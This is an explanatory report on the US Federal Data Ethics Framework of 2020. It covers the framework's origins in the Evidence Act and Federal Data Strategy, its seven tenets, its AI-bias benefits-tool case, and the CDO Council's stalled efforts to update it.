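# The Federal Data Ethics Framework and responsible data use in US government AI

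## What is the Federal Data Ethics Framework, and where did it come from?

The Federal Data Strategy's *Data Ethics Framework* (the Framework) is a 28-page guidance document for people who work with data for the US government. The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs buildings, purchasing and shared services for the rest of the federal government, led the drafting and released the final version in December 2020. Its core is seven high-level principles, or tenets, on subjects such as privacy, honesty and accountability. Each comes with recommendations for leaders and for ordinary users of data, and most also come with a list of relevant laws. Two worked examples follow, one about bias in artificial intelligence.

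The Framework creates no legal duties, but it is meant for a wide range of readers, including officials deciding benefits claims, Census Bureau statisticians and contractors building predictive models. The General Services Administration (GSA) wrote it because the Federal Data Strategy, a government-wide plan for managing data, required it to. That plan was developed at around the same time as a new law that required every agency to have a chief data officer.

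### The Evidence Act and the chief data officers

The statute is the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, usually called the Evidence Act, which became law in January 2019. Its text, the U.S. Congress' *115th Congress Public Law 435*, requires each agency head to designate a chief data officer (CDO), who must be an employee with demonstrated training and experience in managing data and cannot be a political appointee.

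Congress gave CDOs fourteen functions. The first is "lifecycle data management", the care of data from collection to disposal. CDOs also manage the agency's data assets, which includes standardising formats, sharing data and publishing what the law allows. They coordinate with other officials who generate, use or protect data, help the agency's evaluation officer obtain data for judging whether programmes work, and report to Congress each year on the agency's compliance. Where statistical law requires it, a CDO must hand responsibilities over to the head of the agency's statistical unit. Congress did not mention ethics in any of the fourteen functions. The executive branch added that part of the job through its own plans.

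The same Act set up the CDO Council inside the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda direct federal agencies. Every agency's CDO sits on it. Its first function is to set government-wide best practices for how agencies produce, use, protect and share data. Its others are to encourage data-sharing agreements between agencies, find ways to produce better evidence for policy, consult the public about access to federal data, and evaluate new technology.

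Lawmakers made the CDO posts permanent but set the Council to end two years after the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on the Council's work. GAO delivered that report, *Chief Data Officer Council* (2022), on 15 December 2022, so the Council's statutory basis lapsed on 15 December 2024. A bill to give it seven more years had cleared the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that September, but the committee's report, *Modernizing Data Practices to Improve Government Act* (2024), came out four days after the lapse. *Re-establishing the Chief Data Officer Council* (2025), a memorandum from OMB director Shalanda Young, then restored the Council on OMB's own authority, with the same five functions and membership. The Council now exists under that memorandum, which a later director could presumably withdraw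 without going to Congress.

The Council is still active. In August 2026 it published a 78-page guide to help agencies describe their data for the public inventories that the Evidence Act requires, according to FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing. Data leaders are looking to help* (2026). However, *State of the Evidence Act in 2026*, by Ma and three colleagues at the Data Foundation (2026), found that 12 of 72 positions for CDOs, evaluation officers and statistical officials at 24 major agencies were vacant in October 2026.

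### The Federal Data Strategy and Action 14

The Federal Data Strategy began separately from the Evidence Act. In March 2018 the Trump administration made better use of data one of its management goals for the whole government. Nearly 50 career staff from different agencies then worked on a strategy from June 2018 to August 2019, and they received 601 written comments along the way. OMB issued the principles and practices in June 2019. The first yearly plan, the Federal Data Strategy's *2020 Action Plan*, followed that December. (The Framework gives December 2019 as the date of the strategy itself, which can confuse anyone who looks for the earlier memorandum.)

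The strategy consists of a mission statement, ten principles, forty practices and annual action plans. The principles are meant to last indefinitely. The practices set goals for the next five to ten years, and each annual plan turns some of them into actions with deadlines. The first principle, "Uphold Ethics", is that agencies should "monitor and assess the implications of federal data practices for the public" and design checks and balances that serve the public good. Some of the practices also concern ethics, such as letting people see and correct federal data about themselves, as far as the law allows, and checking data releases for the risk that someone could identify the people in them. But each of these aims is only a sentence long, and an official would have found little in either list about how to think through a hard case.

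Action 14 of the 2020 plan, "Develop a Data Ethics Framework", made GSA responsible for a framework that would help agencies identify and assess the benefits and risks of the data they acquire, manage and use. The plan had twenty actions: six for every agency, four for groups of agencies with a common interest, and ten, including Action 14, that a single agency or council would complete for the benefit of all. The strategy team wanted the framework to be "broad and flexible", made of principles that officials could apply to their own circumstances. The team gave reducing bias in AI and machine learning systems as an example, so the framework was meant to cover AI from the start.

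The timetable was short. GSA had until 30 June 2020 to work with the CDO Council and the Interagency Council on Statistical Policy (ICSP), the council of federal statistical officials, to first examine the ethical problems that arise as data pass through an agency. GSA was to release the framework and its worked examples by 31 December, after which the two councils would take over, with a review every 24 months. The strategy team wrote that building ethics into data management would also take "substantial and long-term cultural change", with training for staff at all levels and leadership from CDOs and statistical officials.

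### How GSA and its partners wrote it

When the Action Plan came out, a review was already under way to find common themes in data ethics frameworks from other countries, organisations and advocacy groups. GSA then formed an interagency team. The Framework describes it as a team of 14 government leaders, but the list of members has 16 names. Two of the 16 worked at GSA, which may explain the difference.

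Trey Bradley, who managed data programmes at GSA, led the work. He and two other members had also helped to write the Federal Data Strategy. The rest came from a range of agencies, including the Internal Revenue Service, the State Department, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Archives. Three were chief data officers, at the Department of Transportation, the Air Force and the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service. Others were statisticians, privacy officials and records managers. Every member was a federal official, and none had a job title in ethics or civil rights. The team was a reasonable choice to write a handbook on handling data carefully, but a less obvious one to judge who is harmed when an agency uses data badly. It relied more on what other people told it for that.

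The team received advice from the CDO Council, the ICSP and the Federal Privacy Council, which brings together agencies' senior privacy officials. In an email headed *Your Opportunity to Comment on Two Federal Data Strategy Products* (2020), GSA invited comments from subject experts, data ethics leaders, federal councils and the public between 2 and 16 September 2020. Two weeks was a short comment period for a document meant to cover every kind of federal data. *Trump Administration Releases Draft Framework for the Ethical Use of Data*, an article in the trade publication Nextgov, listed the draft's seven tenets, which the team reordered and reworded before the final version.

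The Action Plan had also proposed that agencies pilot a prototype on their own data and report on its usefulness and drawbacks. The Framework's acknowledgements credit the drafting team and the three councils but do not mention any pilots. If no agency ran one, the drafters had expert opinion on the text but had not tested it in practice.

GSA finished the framework a few weeks before the deadline. The Federal Data Strategy's *Data Skills Catalog and Data Ethics Framework Now Available* (2020), dated 1 December, announced both the framework and the catalogue of data skills.

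### What the Framework means by data ethics, and who should use it

The Federal Data Ethics Framework defines data ethics as "the norms of behavior that promote appropriate judgments and accountability" when people acquire, manage or use data, with the goals of "protecting civil liberties, minimizing risks to individuals and society ...". These goals can conflict. Linking tax records to health records might show which programmes help sick people stay in work, but it would also make any leak more harmful to those people. The definition does not rank the goals or give a formula for trading one against another.

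The framework's tenets are deliberately written as principles to guide decisions case by case. The document opens with a passage from the statistician David J. Hand, who argues that the ethical problems of data depend too much on context, and change too fast, for "simple formulaic answers", and recommends such principles instead.

The Framework is for anyone who works with federal data or leads such work, including employees, contractors, grantees, researchers and other partners who act for the government. Its list of leaders begins with CDOs, followed by statistical officials, evaluation officers and heads of agencies. It also lists data scientists, programme staff, policymakers, press officers and members of the public who use federal data.

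The tenets apply to all types and uses of data, but the framework accepts that weather data need less scrutiny than information given under a promise of confidentiality, and it leaves each agency to judge the level of risk. It also borrows a distinction from federal law between statistical and non-statistical uses. A statistical use describes a group without identifying the people or organisations in it. Non-statistical uses include running a programme, enforcing the law and deciding whether a particular applicant gets Social Security or food assistance. If an agency collects data only for statistics under a pledge of confidentiality, the Evidence Act bars it from disclosing them in identifiable form for any other use without the informed consent of the people or organisations concerned. The framework notes that data for non-statistical uses do not have the same institutional structures,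 safeguards and explicit legal authorities around them. An official's own judgment therefore matters most for these uses, because the special protections are weaker and a particular person can lose money or liberty.

### Binding law and voluntary ethics

The Federal Data Ethics Framework says it has no "requirements or mandates of its own". An employee who ignores a tenet has not broken any rule for that reason alone, and a person harmed by an agency cannot sue under the Framework. The Framework does refer to existing binding rules. The first tenet is to follow the law, and the lists under the other tenets include the Freedom of Information Act, the Paperwork Reduction Act, the health privacy law HIPAA and the statute that protects census answers.

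The Privacy Act of 1974 appears in several of these lists and is the most general of the laws on personal records. It covers records about US citizens and permanent residents that an agency keeps in a system it searches by name or another identifier, such as a Social Security number. The agency must publish a notice describing each system, may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to its lawful purposes, and may not disclose a record without the person's written consent unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. People can ask to see and correct their own records and can sue an agency that breaks the rules.

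The Framework's first reason for adding voluntary principles to existing law is that laws tend to address past problems and may not keep pace with technology. The Privacy Act's main protections, for example, depend on whether an agency looks records up by name or identifier. That test suited the filing systems of 1974 but is awkward for software that finds patterns across millions of records at once. The law does not always lag, though. The Framework warns of the "mosaic effect", in which data that are harmless alone reveal someone's identity when combined with other data. Congress had already addressed that risk in the Evidence Act, which requires agencies to weigh it, among other things, before they publish a dataset.

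The second reason is that, as the Framework states, "legal compliance does not guarantee ethical behavior". This would be true even if the law were perfectly up to date. An analyst who presents a finding without mentioning that the data leave out most of a rural community may well have broken no statute, but officials who rely on the finding will make worse decisions about that community. Laws are poor at catching this kind of failure because so much depends on what the analyst knew and what the audience needed to hear.

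The framework also had a practical motive, since federal agencies depend on people's willingness to hand over information. Its drafters list greater public trust among the benefits they hoped for. Congress had found in the Evidence Act that statistics become less accurate and less complete when people lose faith in promises of confidentiality.

A gap in the law can be as much a reason for better law as for guidance. But GSA's team had no power to legislate, and its assignment under Action 14 was to produce principles.

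## What do the seven tenets ask, and how do they apply to an AI system?

Under each tenet, the Federal Data Ethics Framework gives separate advice to leaders (anyone who supervises work with data) and data users (anyone who handles data). Broadly, leaders set up procedures, and data users follow them and record what they did. The advice to leaders usually matters more, because even a careful analyst cannot follow a procedure that nobody created.

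The order of the tenets changed during drafting. In the Federal Data Strategy's September 2020 draft, respect for the public came last and privacy came sixth, behind honesty, accountability, transparency and keeping up with data science. In the final version, respect for the public is second and privacy is third. Neither version gives earlier tenets priority over later ones, so the move did not change what anyone has to do. But putting respect for the public last was odd, because the draft already described the public good as the goal that all the other tenets support.

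### Tenets 1 to 3: the law, the public and privacy

Tenet 1 is to uphold "applicable statutes, regulations, professional practices, and ethical standards". Leaders should identify which laws and professional codes apply to their organisation, explain them to staff, and write agency-level guidance on data ethics. Data users should learn the rules for the types of data they handle and follow their profession's code if it has one. The final version gives leaders more to do than the draft, which only encouraged them to "support" ethical standards related to data.

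Under Tenet 2, respect for the public, individuals and communities, a data project should have a clear benefit to society, and the people running it should consider whom it might hurt. Leaders should have procedures for reducing harm that the agency cannot avoid and for consulting the people affected. Data users who deliver a service should talk to the people their data describe. After the draft, the team added "differential" impacts to those officials should consider, and named federally recognised Tribes, Alaska Natives and local governments as communities to consider separately. For example, a new online form could cut the average wait for a payment but exclude people on a reservation with poor internet access.

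Tenet 3 covers privacy, meaning freedom from unwarranted intrusion into private life, and confidentiality, meaning protection of personal information from improper access and use. Leaders should watch for technology that makes it easier to identify people in published data, and have a plan for telling people about a breach. Data users should access sensitive data only with approval and use it only for authorised purposes.

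The tenet also names nine Fair Information Practice Principles but does not define them. The Federal Privacy Council's *Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs)* traces them to a 1973 report by a government advisory committee on computers and citizens' rights. The Council's definitions come down to this:

| Principle | What an agency should do with personal information |
|---|---|
| Access and amendment | Let people see and correct information about themselves |
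| Accountability | Audit its own compliance, define who is responsible and train staff and contractors |
| Authority | Handle the information only with legal authority, and name that authority in the notice |
| Minimization | Hold only what is relevant and necessary, for only as long as necessary |
| Quality and integrity | Keep it accurate, timely and complete enough to be fair to the person |
| Individual participation | Seek consent as far as practicable, and deal with complaints |
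| Purpose specification and use limitation | State the purpose, then use the information only for that, a compatible purpose or another the law allows |
| Security | Match the safeguards to the harm that loss or misuse would cause |
| Transparency | Give clear notice of what it does with the information |

The draft had eight principles, as did the privacy policy that the Department of Homeland Security adopted in 2008 and described in *Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs)* (2015). The final list has nine because the team combined purpose and use into one principle and added two: authority, and access and amendment. Access and amendment is useful to anyone whose benefits depend on an incorrectly entered income figure. The Framework, which is voluntary, refers readers to these principles. The Federal Privacy Council describes them as "not requirements", although the Privacy Act makes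 parts of them law.

### Tenets 4 to 6: honesty, accountability and transparency

Tenet 4 is to act with honesty, integrity and humility. Leaders should give employees a way to report ethical violations anonymously and assign qualified people to data work. Data users should do only work they are qualified for, record where data came from and who has used them, and disclose any biases they could not remove. The final version added "humility" to the tenet's title, though the draft's text already called for it when officials present data. The final version also added a warning against overgeneralising.

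A smaller edit to Tenet 4 may matter more for AI. The draft advised leaders to limit bias during data collection, and the final version extends this to the whole data lifecycle. Bias in a model can come from choices made long after collection, such as what developers train it to predict. But the matching advice to data users still covers only collection.

Tenet 5 is to hold oneself and others accountable. Leaders should make specific people responsible for ethical questions at each stage, and write ethical principles into contracts and data-sharing agreements. They should set up procedures that let the public see, correct and contest data and findings where appropriate. Data users should follow these agreements and document how they collected, prepared and analysed the data.

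The most important change between the two versions is also in this tenet. In the draft, accountability included "obtaining informed consent before using data for purposes other than the original intent". In the final version, officials should instead inform people of the potential uses of their data. Consent would let people refuse a new use while still allowing the original one. With a notice, they can avoid the new use only by withholding their data altogether, which is hard for a family that needs food assistance.

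The final text does not explain the change. The draft's rule would have been hard to follow, since an agency studying whether an old programme had worked would have needed to find every past applicant and ask for consent. But the framework could have kept consent for new uses that affect the individual and dropped it for statistics. Consent survives in a weaker form, because the individual participation principle under Tenet 3 includes it "to the extent practicable", though an official would have to look up the Federal Privacy Council's definition of the principle to learn this.

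Under Tenet 6, promoting transparency, leaders should set standards for describing methods and models in terms the people concerned can understand, and have a procedure for correcting errors in published work. Data users should document their work clearly enough to explain it, and say what was wrong when they issue a correction.

### Tenet 7 and its advice on AI

Tenet 7 is to stay informed about data management and data science, and it contains most of the Framework's material on AI. The drafters gave three reasons for watching new technology more closely:

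- Responsibility for it may fall to people without the right training or experience.
- Algorithms can make "probabilistic recommendations and decisions", such as accepting an application for benefits, with little human oversight.
- A system may affect groups differently in ways that only deep analysis reveals. The example is facial recognition that benefits one group and has serious negative consequences for another.

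The draft had only the first two. The facial recognition example was an improvement, because a well-trained team with plenty of human oversight could still miss that kind of problem if it looked only at overall accuracy.

Leaders should build a diverse workforce to oversee any large system that learns from data, set up protocols for finding and reducing bias, and ensure that people take part in developing and using advanced methods. Data users should get the necessary training before they apply a technique, and involve human judgment when the technique might interfere with privacy, civil rights or civil liberties.

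A separate box contains nine recommendations for anyone using AI, machine learning or other advanced methods:

- Respect the law and act with integrity in design, development and use.
- Be appropriately open about methods, including models and the data behind them.
- Understand and disclose known limitations, defects and biases.
- Create ways to identify who is responsible and hold them accountable.
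- Evaluate outputs rigorously for bias and reduce it as needed.
- Give priority to "human-centered development and use".
- Explain the design, development and use of the system to non-technical people with a stake in it.
- Learn from best practice in other scientific and technical communities.
- Seek ethical guidance on particular new techniques.

Most of these apply the earlier tenets to software. The recommendation to test outputs for bias comes closest to a technical task, but there is no measure of bias to go with it, no schedule, and no guidance on how much bias is too much. The drafters were open about this. They wrote that the Framework "does not offer in-depth guidance on advanced technologies and computational methods" and referred readers to other federal work. (In the draft the phrase was "specific guidance", which was arguably more accurate.)

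The Federal Data Ethics Framework recommends several documents, including the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), published six months earlier. A benefits office looking for federal advice on AI ethics in 2020 had to rely on this guidance written for intelligence agencies. Like the Federal Data Ethics Framework, it is "not a checklist", but its questions are much more detailed. Staff should ask whether a method without AI would carry less risk, which version of a model was running at any given time, and who has the authority to stop using it.

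### Risk, and the two kinds of data use

The framework gives agencies little guidance on how closely to examine their data. It calls for "a full assessment of potential impacts" when they work with data under privacy and confidentiality protections, and it gives weather data as a low-risk example. But it provides no scale of risk between the two, and no list of uses that always need a full assessment. The draft gave "operational datasets" as its low-risk example, which was a poor choice because the term also covers the applications that a benefits office processes every day.

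A dataset's risk also depends on what the agency does with it. The draft divided uses into those that affect an individual's "rights, privileges, and benefits" and those that only produce aggregated results. In the final version, the team called these nonstatistical and statistical uses, which are the established legal terms. The U.S. Code's *Title 44* (2022) likewise defines a nonstatistical purpose to include any use of identifiable data that affects a particular person's rights, privileges or benefits.

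The history of this line explains why the protections are uneven. *The Evolution and Interpretation of "Statistical Purposes"* (Hawes, Eltinge and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1910, when President Taft promised that nobody could be harmed by answering the census. Michael Hawes, of the Census Bureau, was also on the team that wrote the Framework. Congress lifted the confidentiality of census records in 1942, and the Bureau then gave the Secret Service a list of Japanese Americans living in the Washington area, with their addresses, occupations and citizenship. Congress restored the protection after the war and has strengthened it several times since.

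The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977) proposed the principle behind the modern law, "functional separation", which means keeping information used for research or statistics out of decisions about the individuals concerned. The Privacy Act had created the Commission to recommend further legislation. Under the proposal, researchers could receive administrative records if they showed a need and accepted strict safeguards, but the officials who decide cases should not receive identifiable research data.

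Current law enforces much the same separation for data that people supply under a pledge of confidentiality. Under the U.S. Code, an employee or contractor who knowingly and willfully discloses such data to someone not entitled to receive it commits a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

An automated tool that decides whether someone gets a benefit has a nonstatistical purpose, even though its models are built from statistics, because the legal test is how the data is used, not the method. Hawes and colleagues give the examples of predicting reoffending for criminal sentencing and picking tax returns to audit, where statistical methods can directly harm an individual. They also quote a 1997 OMB order, the basis of today's definitions, which excluded from statistical purposes any decision on "whether a person is eligible for a license, privilege,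 right, grant, or benefit".

Training the model is probably not a statistical use, though a developer might argue that it only finds patterns among past applicants and that the non-statistical use starts when the tool is applied to a new one. The Privacy Protection Study Commission's 1977 definition excluded information intended "in whole or in part" for making decisions about individuals, unless the decision was an integral part of the research itself. The present statute is worded differently, but it covers the development of methods only where they support the description of groups, so training the model would probably not qualify there either.

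The applicant is therefore protected by the Privacy Act and the rules of the particular programme, but not by the special consent rule or the felony penalty. Functional separation keeps survey answers out of the caseworker's file, but it was not designed to make decisions by the caseworker or the software fair. The Framework relies on its voluntary tenets for fairness, and its longest example on the subject shows how much they can do.

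### The benefits tool that nobody could check

The example is a scenario called "Artificial Intelligence & Bias". An agency hires an outside party to build a tool that decides who is eligible for a benefits programme. Its models use employment and financial records from different parts of the agency to estimate each applicant's chances of success in the programme. The tool runs for over two years, makes thousands of decisions, saves much manual work and identifies potential fraud.

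Then Judy, who works in the agency's outreach department, gets more and more complaints from applicants who believe the tool wrongly screened them out. Her managers request an internal review. The reviewers find that data-sharing agreements required the original data to be destroyed once the tool went live, so the agency can no longer reproduce the tool or properly examine parts of it.

In the draft, the agreements required the code to be destroyed along with the data. The final version mentions only the data, which leaves the agency slightly better off. If it still has the working tool, it could submit invented applications that differ in one detail and compare the results, or check approval rates across groups. It could not find out whether the records behind the models were skewed. Despite its title, the scenario never establishes that the tool was biased, only that the agency has received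 complaints and has no good way to tell whether they are right.

Twenty questions follow, four of them general and sixteen arranged by stage of the data lifecycle. The general questions refer readers to Tenets 2, 3, 5 and 7 but not to Tenet 4, which is strange because the case is about bias and Tenet 4 contains the advice on disclosing and limiting it. The lifecycle questions come with short hints but no tenet numbers, so readers have to work out which tenets apply.

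At the collection stage, the agency asks whether it may collect the data at all, whether each item serves a distinct purpose, whether applicants should know how it will use their information, and how bias might enter. Tenet 3 covers purpose and minimisation, and Tenet 2 covers the effect on different communities. If the programme had served few people from some area, a model trained on its records would have little evidence about how applicants from there would do.

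During processing, the agency combines records from different offices. If it attaches someone else's wages to an application, the tool may refuse an eligible person, and neither the applicant nor the staff may learn why. The Federal Data Ethics Framework asks whether someone should oversee this linking and whether the agency should document how the linking affects data quality. Both questions fall under Tenet 5 and under the privacy principle of quality and integrity in Tenet 3.

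**Dissemination.** The only question at this stage is what leaders and data users should have considered when they arranged the agreement with the outside party. It is the most important question in the case because two tenets conflict. Under Tenet 3, an agency should keep personal information no longer than necessary, so a clause requiring deletion looks responsible, but under Tenet 5 the agency should document its decisions well enough for someone to audit them. The staff who deleted the data followed Tenet 5's advice to data users to uphold data use agreements. The leaders had made the mistake earlier, when they agreed to the terms. A sensible agreement might have let the agency keep a locked copy for a fixed period, only for audits and appeals.

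**Use.** The Federal Data Ethics Framework asks how much human judgment goes into the decisions (Tenet 7), whether anyone reviews the tool's recommendations, and whether applicants should know about the tool (Tenet 6) and be able to contest its decisions (Tenet 5). It also asks how often the agency checks for "data drift" and "model decay". Drift happens when new applicants differ from the people in the training data, for instance after a wave of layoffs, so that the model's predictions get worse. Drift could explain complaints that rise only after a tool has run for some time, but so could an increase in applications. The usual way to check is to compare recent applicants with the training data, which no longer exist.

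**Storage and disposal.** The last questions are whether the agency should have stored the data and code and documented its methods and results, and whether it needs a procedure for disposing of the data after a certain time. Under both Tenets 4 and 5, data users should keep this kind of record. Good documentation would have helped the reviewers even without the data.

The framework calls the scenario "open-ended" and supplies no answers. Some of the questions have fairly obvious answers, since few readers will conclude that the agency was right to keep nothing. Others require a number or rule that the scenario does not provide, such as how often to test the tool, what rate of wrongful refusals is acceptable, or when a person must review a decision. This works well enough for training, because staff learn more from arguing about a case than from reading its solution. An official in Judy's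 position who was handling real complaints would have a good list of topics for a meeting but no way to tell whether the agency had done enough.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's guide has no thresholds either, but answering some of its questions would have exposed the problem before the agency bought the tool. Under the guide, staff should ask what limits might follow if an outside developer treats its methods as proprietary, and what information they need, at a minimum, before approving a system. After answering the second question, the agency would have found it hard to sign an agreement that destroyed the evidence.

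The Framework's case does not address whether the agency should suspend the tool while it investigates, or what the agency owes the people it may have wrongly turned away over the previous two years. Tenet 2 advises leaders to have procedures for mitigating harm, and OMB later made some safeguards mandatory for tools like this one. But in the scenario, the tool appears to keep deciding applications during the review.

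## What were chief data officers expected to do with it, and what happened?

Under the Federal Data Ethics Framework, chief data officers (CDOs) were among the leaders who should put its tenets into practice in their own agencies. There is little evidence about whether they did, partly because no rule required agencies to report on it. Through the CDO Council, CDOs were also supposed to update the Framework every 24 months with the Interagency Council on Statistical Policy (ICSP). By late November 2026, nearly six years after publication, the CDO Council had begun a review, but no new edition had appeared in the government's repository of data guidance.

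### Work inside the agency

The advice to leaders in the framework's tenets gave a chief data officer many things to set up, including agency standards, training, reporting channels and data-sharing terms. The framework also recommended policies to protect people who report problems, and suggested that agencies consider a central source of guidance.

The Federal Data Strategy team did not reserve any of these tasks for CDOs. Its examples of agency leaders also include statistical officials, evaluation officers, chief information officers, privacy officers, information security officers and general counsels. Sharing the work makes some sense, since a CDO cannot rewrite contracts without lawyers. But when seven kinds of senior official share a recommendation, each can assume that another is handling it. Tenet 5's advice to name a responsible person would solve this problem if someone first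 decided who should name that person.

Adams and Hall (2025), in *2025 CDO Council Survey Results*, found that many CDOs had primary responsibility for data governance, analytics, strategy and open data, in addition to any work on the Framework. Respondents often had no responsibility for records management. In the Framework's benefits tool case, where the mistake was an agreement to destroy records, such a CDO might never have seen the clause. About 22% of respondents were interim, and only three managed data skills training day to day, down from seven a year earlier.

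These figures are weak evidence. Adams and Hall received 30 responses from 29 agencies, out of about 100 CDOs. The 2024 survey had 42 responses, so any change may only reflect who answered. CDOs with no staff are probably also less likely to fill in a survey.

OMB was slow to explain even the duties that the law imposed. It shared a draft of its Evidence Act guidance on open data with the CDO Council in September 2020, but the final version took years, as FedScoop reported, and OMB issued it in January 2025. A CDO could reasonably put the data inventory that Congress required ahead of a voluntary code of ethics.

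### The 24-month schedule

Under the September 2020 draft, the two councils were to update the Framework "regularly". The final version changed this to every 24 months, making updates due in December 2022, 2024 and 2026. The 2020 Action Plan had called for a review at that interval, which could have left the text unchanged, but the Framework calls for an update.

The CDO Council took more than a year to organise itself for the task. GovCIO Media's *Federal CDO Council Talks Growth, RFI in First Public Meeting* reports that the Council's chair, Ted Kaouk, listed the Framework among its accomplishments at that meeting, in October 2021. In March 2022, nine months before the first update was due, the Council voted to create a Data Ethics and Equity Working Group. The group planned to update the Framework with the ICSP and others, promote it through discussions and example cases, write a data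 ethics playbook, and identify what training agencies needed. The rest of its planned work was on equity, including sharing data that agencies could use to analyse it.

The third of the Council's four goals for 2022/2023 was to support "the application of data ethics and equity". But the CDO Council's *Report to Congress and the Office of Management and Budget* (2022), which came out in the month of the first deadline, lists only three accomplishments for the working group. The members had formed the group, talked to others in government and abroad, and become familiar with the Framework "in preparation for a framework review process". The review had apparently not started, even though the update was due.

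The CDO Council had started reviewing the Framework by the following February. At its next public meeting, on 10 February, someone asked what it was doing about equity in data, and the Council reported in a written summary of the answers that it was "currently reviewing" the Framework (CDO Council, 2023). The Council's next annual review, *Year in Review 2023* (CDO Council, 2023), does not mention that work. It lists papers on data sharing, analytics and the value of CDOs, and mentions the ethics group only in a passage on the Council's history. In the version that the Council's web staff put in place the following February, *CDO Council 2024 Review* (Dalboe, 2024) reports two new working groups, a hiring toolkit and draft guidelines on AI security, but nothing on data ethics. Kirsten Dalboe had by then succeeded Kaouk as chair.

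The ethics and equity group may never have had much standing. The CDO Council's list of former leaders includes the heads of six other working groups but no head of this one. The list may be incomplete. If it is complete, the group had nobody on the executive committee, where the chairs of active working groups sit.

The Council's statutory authority expired in December 2024, the month of the second deadline. OMB restored the Council a month later, so the lapse can explain only a short delay. The review had also disappeared from the public record well before the lapse.

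On 30 September 2025, Dalboe signed the CDO Council's new charter, *Federal Chief Data Officers (CDO) Council Charter* (2025), which does not mention ethics. The goals in the previous charter did not mention ethics either, but one of them was to lead on delivering the Federal Data Strategy's Action Plan, which is where the Framework came from. The new charter replaces that goal with leadership on data governance "in alignment with Administration priorities". It also gives the chief AI officers, who oversee AI in each agency, a non-voting representative on the Council.

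By 2026 the CDO Council had three working groups, on the business of data, customer experience and data-driven government, and two committees, for small and large agencies. None of them is devoted to ethics. The Council's web page, *Chief Data Officers Council*, comes closest to the subject when it uses the word "responsible" about adopting AI, connecting government data to AI and sharing data between agencies.

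In late November 2026 the government's repository, *Data management & governance*, still offered a 28-page edition of the Framework, the same length as the original. The repository also carries the Council's 2025 survey and a 70-page guide to data security from May 2025, so it would probably include a revised Framework if one existed.

### Why the review faded

The Council's review of 2023, published while President Biden was in office, already mentioned the group only as history, which suggests that it ended before the change of administration in January 2025. A group with "equity" in its name would probably have struggled after that change. Kaouk had presented ethics and equity as a goal that reflected Biden's priorities, as Federal News Network reported from the 2023 meeting. In February 2025 the Council's web staff changed an aim to promote an "inclusive and diverse" community of CDOs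 to a "robust and engaged" one, in an edit that km719 (2025) logged on GitHub as *Feature/ritm1292302*. The same round of edits replaced the text of the 2024 review, so that review can't be used to confirm when the group ended.

A more likely reason is that nobody outside the Council was checking. When the Government Accountability Office examined the Council in December 2022, it found success in each of the core statutory missions, according to *Senate Report 118-324*, and made no recommendations. Updating the Framework was not one of those missions, so the Council could receive a clean report even though it missed its first deadline that same month.

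The Federal Data Strategy, the larger plan behind the Framework, had also stalled. *Reviving and Reimagining the Federal Data Strategy for Mission Success* (2023), a report by the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), found that OMB had published no yearly action plan after the one for 2021 and had not reported progress on that one. It also found that the OMB committee created to drive the strategy had done nothing to advance it. Without new action plans, there was no list of tasks where updating the Data Ethics Framework could be given a deadline and an owner.

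### Did agencies use it?

The most useful evidence is a comparison within the Council's 2022 report to Congress. Kaouk and his colleagues named agencies that had put the Council's other products to work:

- The Department of Veterans Affairs used its recommendations on data inventories.
- The Department of Commerce used its data-sharing report while building a catalogue of template agreements.
- GSA used its tools for finding gaps in staff skills.
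- The Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management drew on its report about human resources dashboards.

They named no agency that had used the Framework, which was then two years old. Some agencies may have built a policy or a course around the tenets without telling the Council. But the Council was collecting success stories for Congress and had good reason to include one about ethics.

Much of the Framework's intended use would go unrecorded, such as when an analyst reads Tenet 4 and then adds a sentence about missing data to a briefing.

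The tenets might also have appeared in the Council's work on data sharing. According to the CDO Council's *Data Sharing* page, the working group's remit included the "legal, ethical, and policy challenges" of moving data between agencies. But when the group surveyed its members, the topics it reported were drafting problems, legal and privacy restrictions, and how to store agreements. Those issues can stop an agreement from being signed, so it is natural that they came first.

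By 2025, some CDOs did want help with the ethics of AI. In write-in answers to the survey, they asked the Council to press industry for "ethical practices and quality testing standards" and to share information on monitoring bias and drift. Each request came from a single answer, so we can't tell how many CDOs agreed. The Framework's benefits case had raised the need to monitor drift in 2020, and five years later at least one CDO was still looking for examples of how to do it well.

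### Too general, or flexible enough?

ITIF attributed the poor take-up of the Federal Data Strategy to its distance from agencies' actual business. It said agencies gave priority to their own data strategies, which fitted their aims better, and that the federal strategy did not tie its mission clearly to government-wide priorities. ITIF was criticising the whole strategy, but the same criticism applies to the Data Ethics Framework, whose seven tenets must suit both weather data and benefit claims.

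The Federal Data Ethics Framework sets out general tenets rather than detailed rules, partly so that statisticians, programme managers and contractors would all start from the same considerations, which each agency would adapt to its own risks. Detailed rules that suited the Census Bureau would be of little use in a benefits office, and detailed rules about AI written in 2020 would look dated by now. By this reasoning, the framework did not fail because agencies preferred their own strategies, as long as those strategies included its tenets.

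This argument for flexibility holds only if someone turns the principles into instructions for a particular kind of work. The Federal Data Ethics Framework left that step to agencies. The working group's playbook and additional cases would have helped, but neither appears among the publications in the Council's 2022 report or its 2023 review. The flexibility was defensible, but agencies lacked the material that should have followed the framework.

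### The British revision

The UK government had a similar problem with its own data ethics framework. The Government Digital Service revised the framework in 2020 after asking about the previous version and finding "little awareness" of it across the public sector, according to Computer Weekly's *Government updates data ethics framework*.

GDS revised the framework again in December 2025 and renamed it the Data and AI Ethics Framework. Staff gathered feedback from more than 100 users across government through surveys, workshops and interviews, and tested drafts with departments and outside experts, according to Data in Government's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025). They extended the scope to AI and other algorithmic tools, and added privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability to the existing principles of fairness, accountability and transparency.

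They also added a self-assessment tool that project teams can use with the framework to identify risks and impacts. This is the clearest practical difference from the American document. A manager or auditor can read and challenge a completed assessment, but an official who has thought carefully about the seven tenets may have no record of it to show them.

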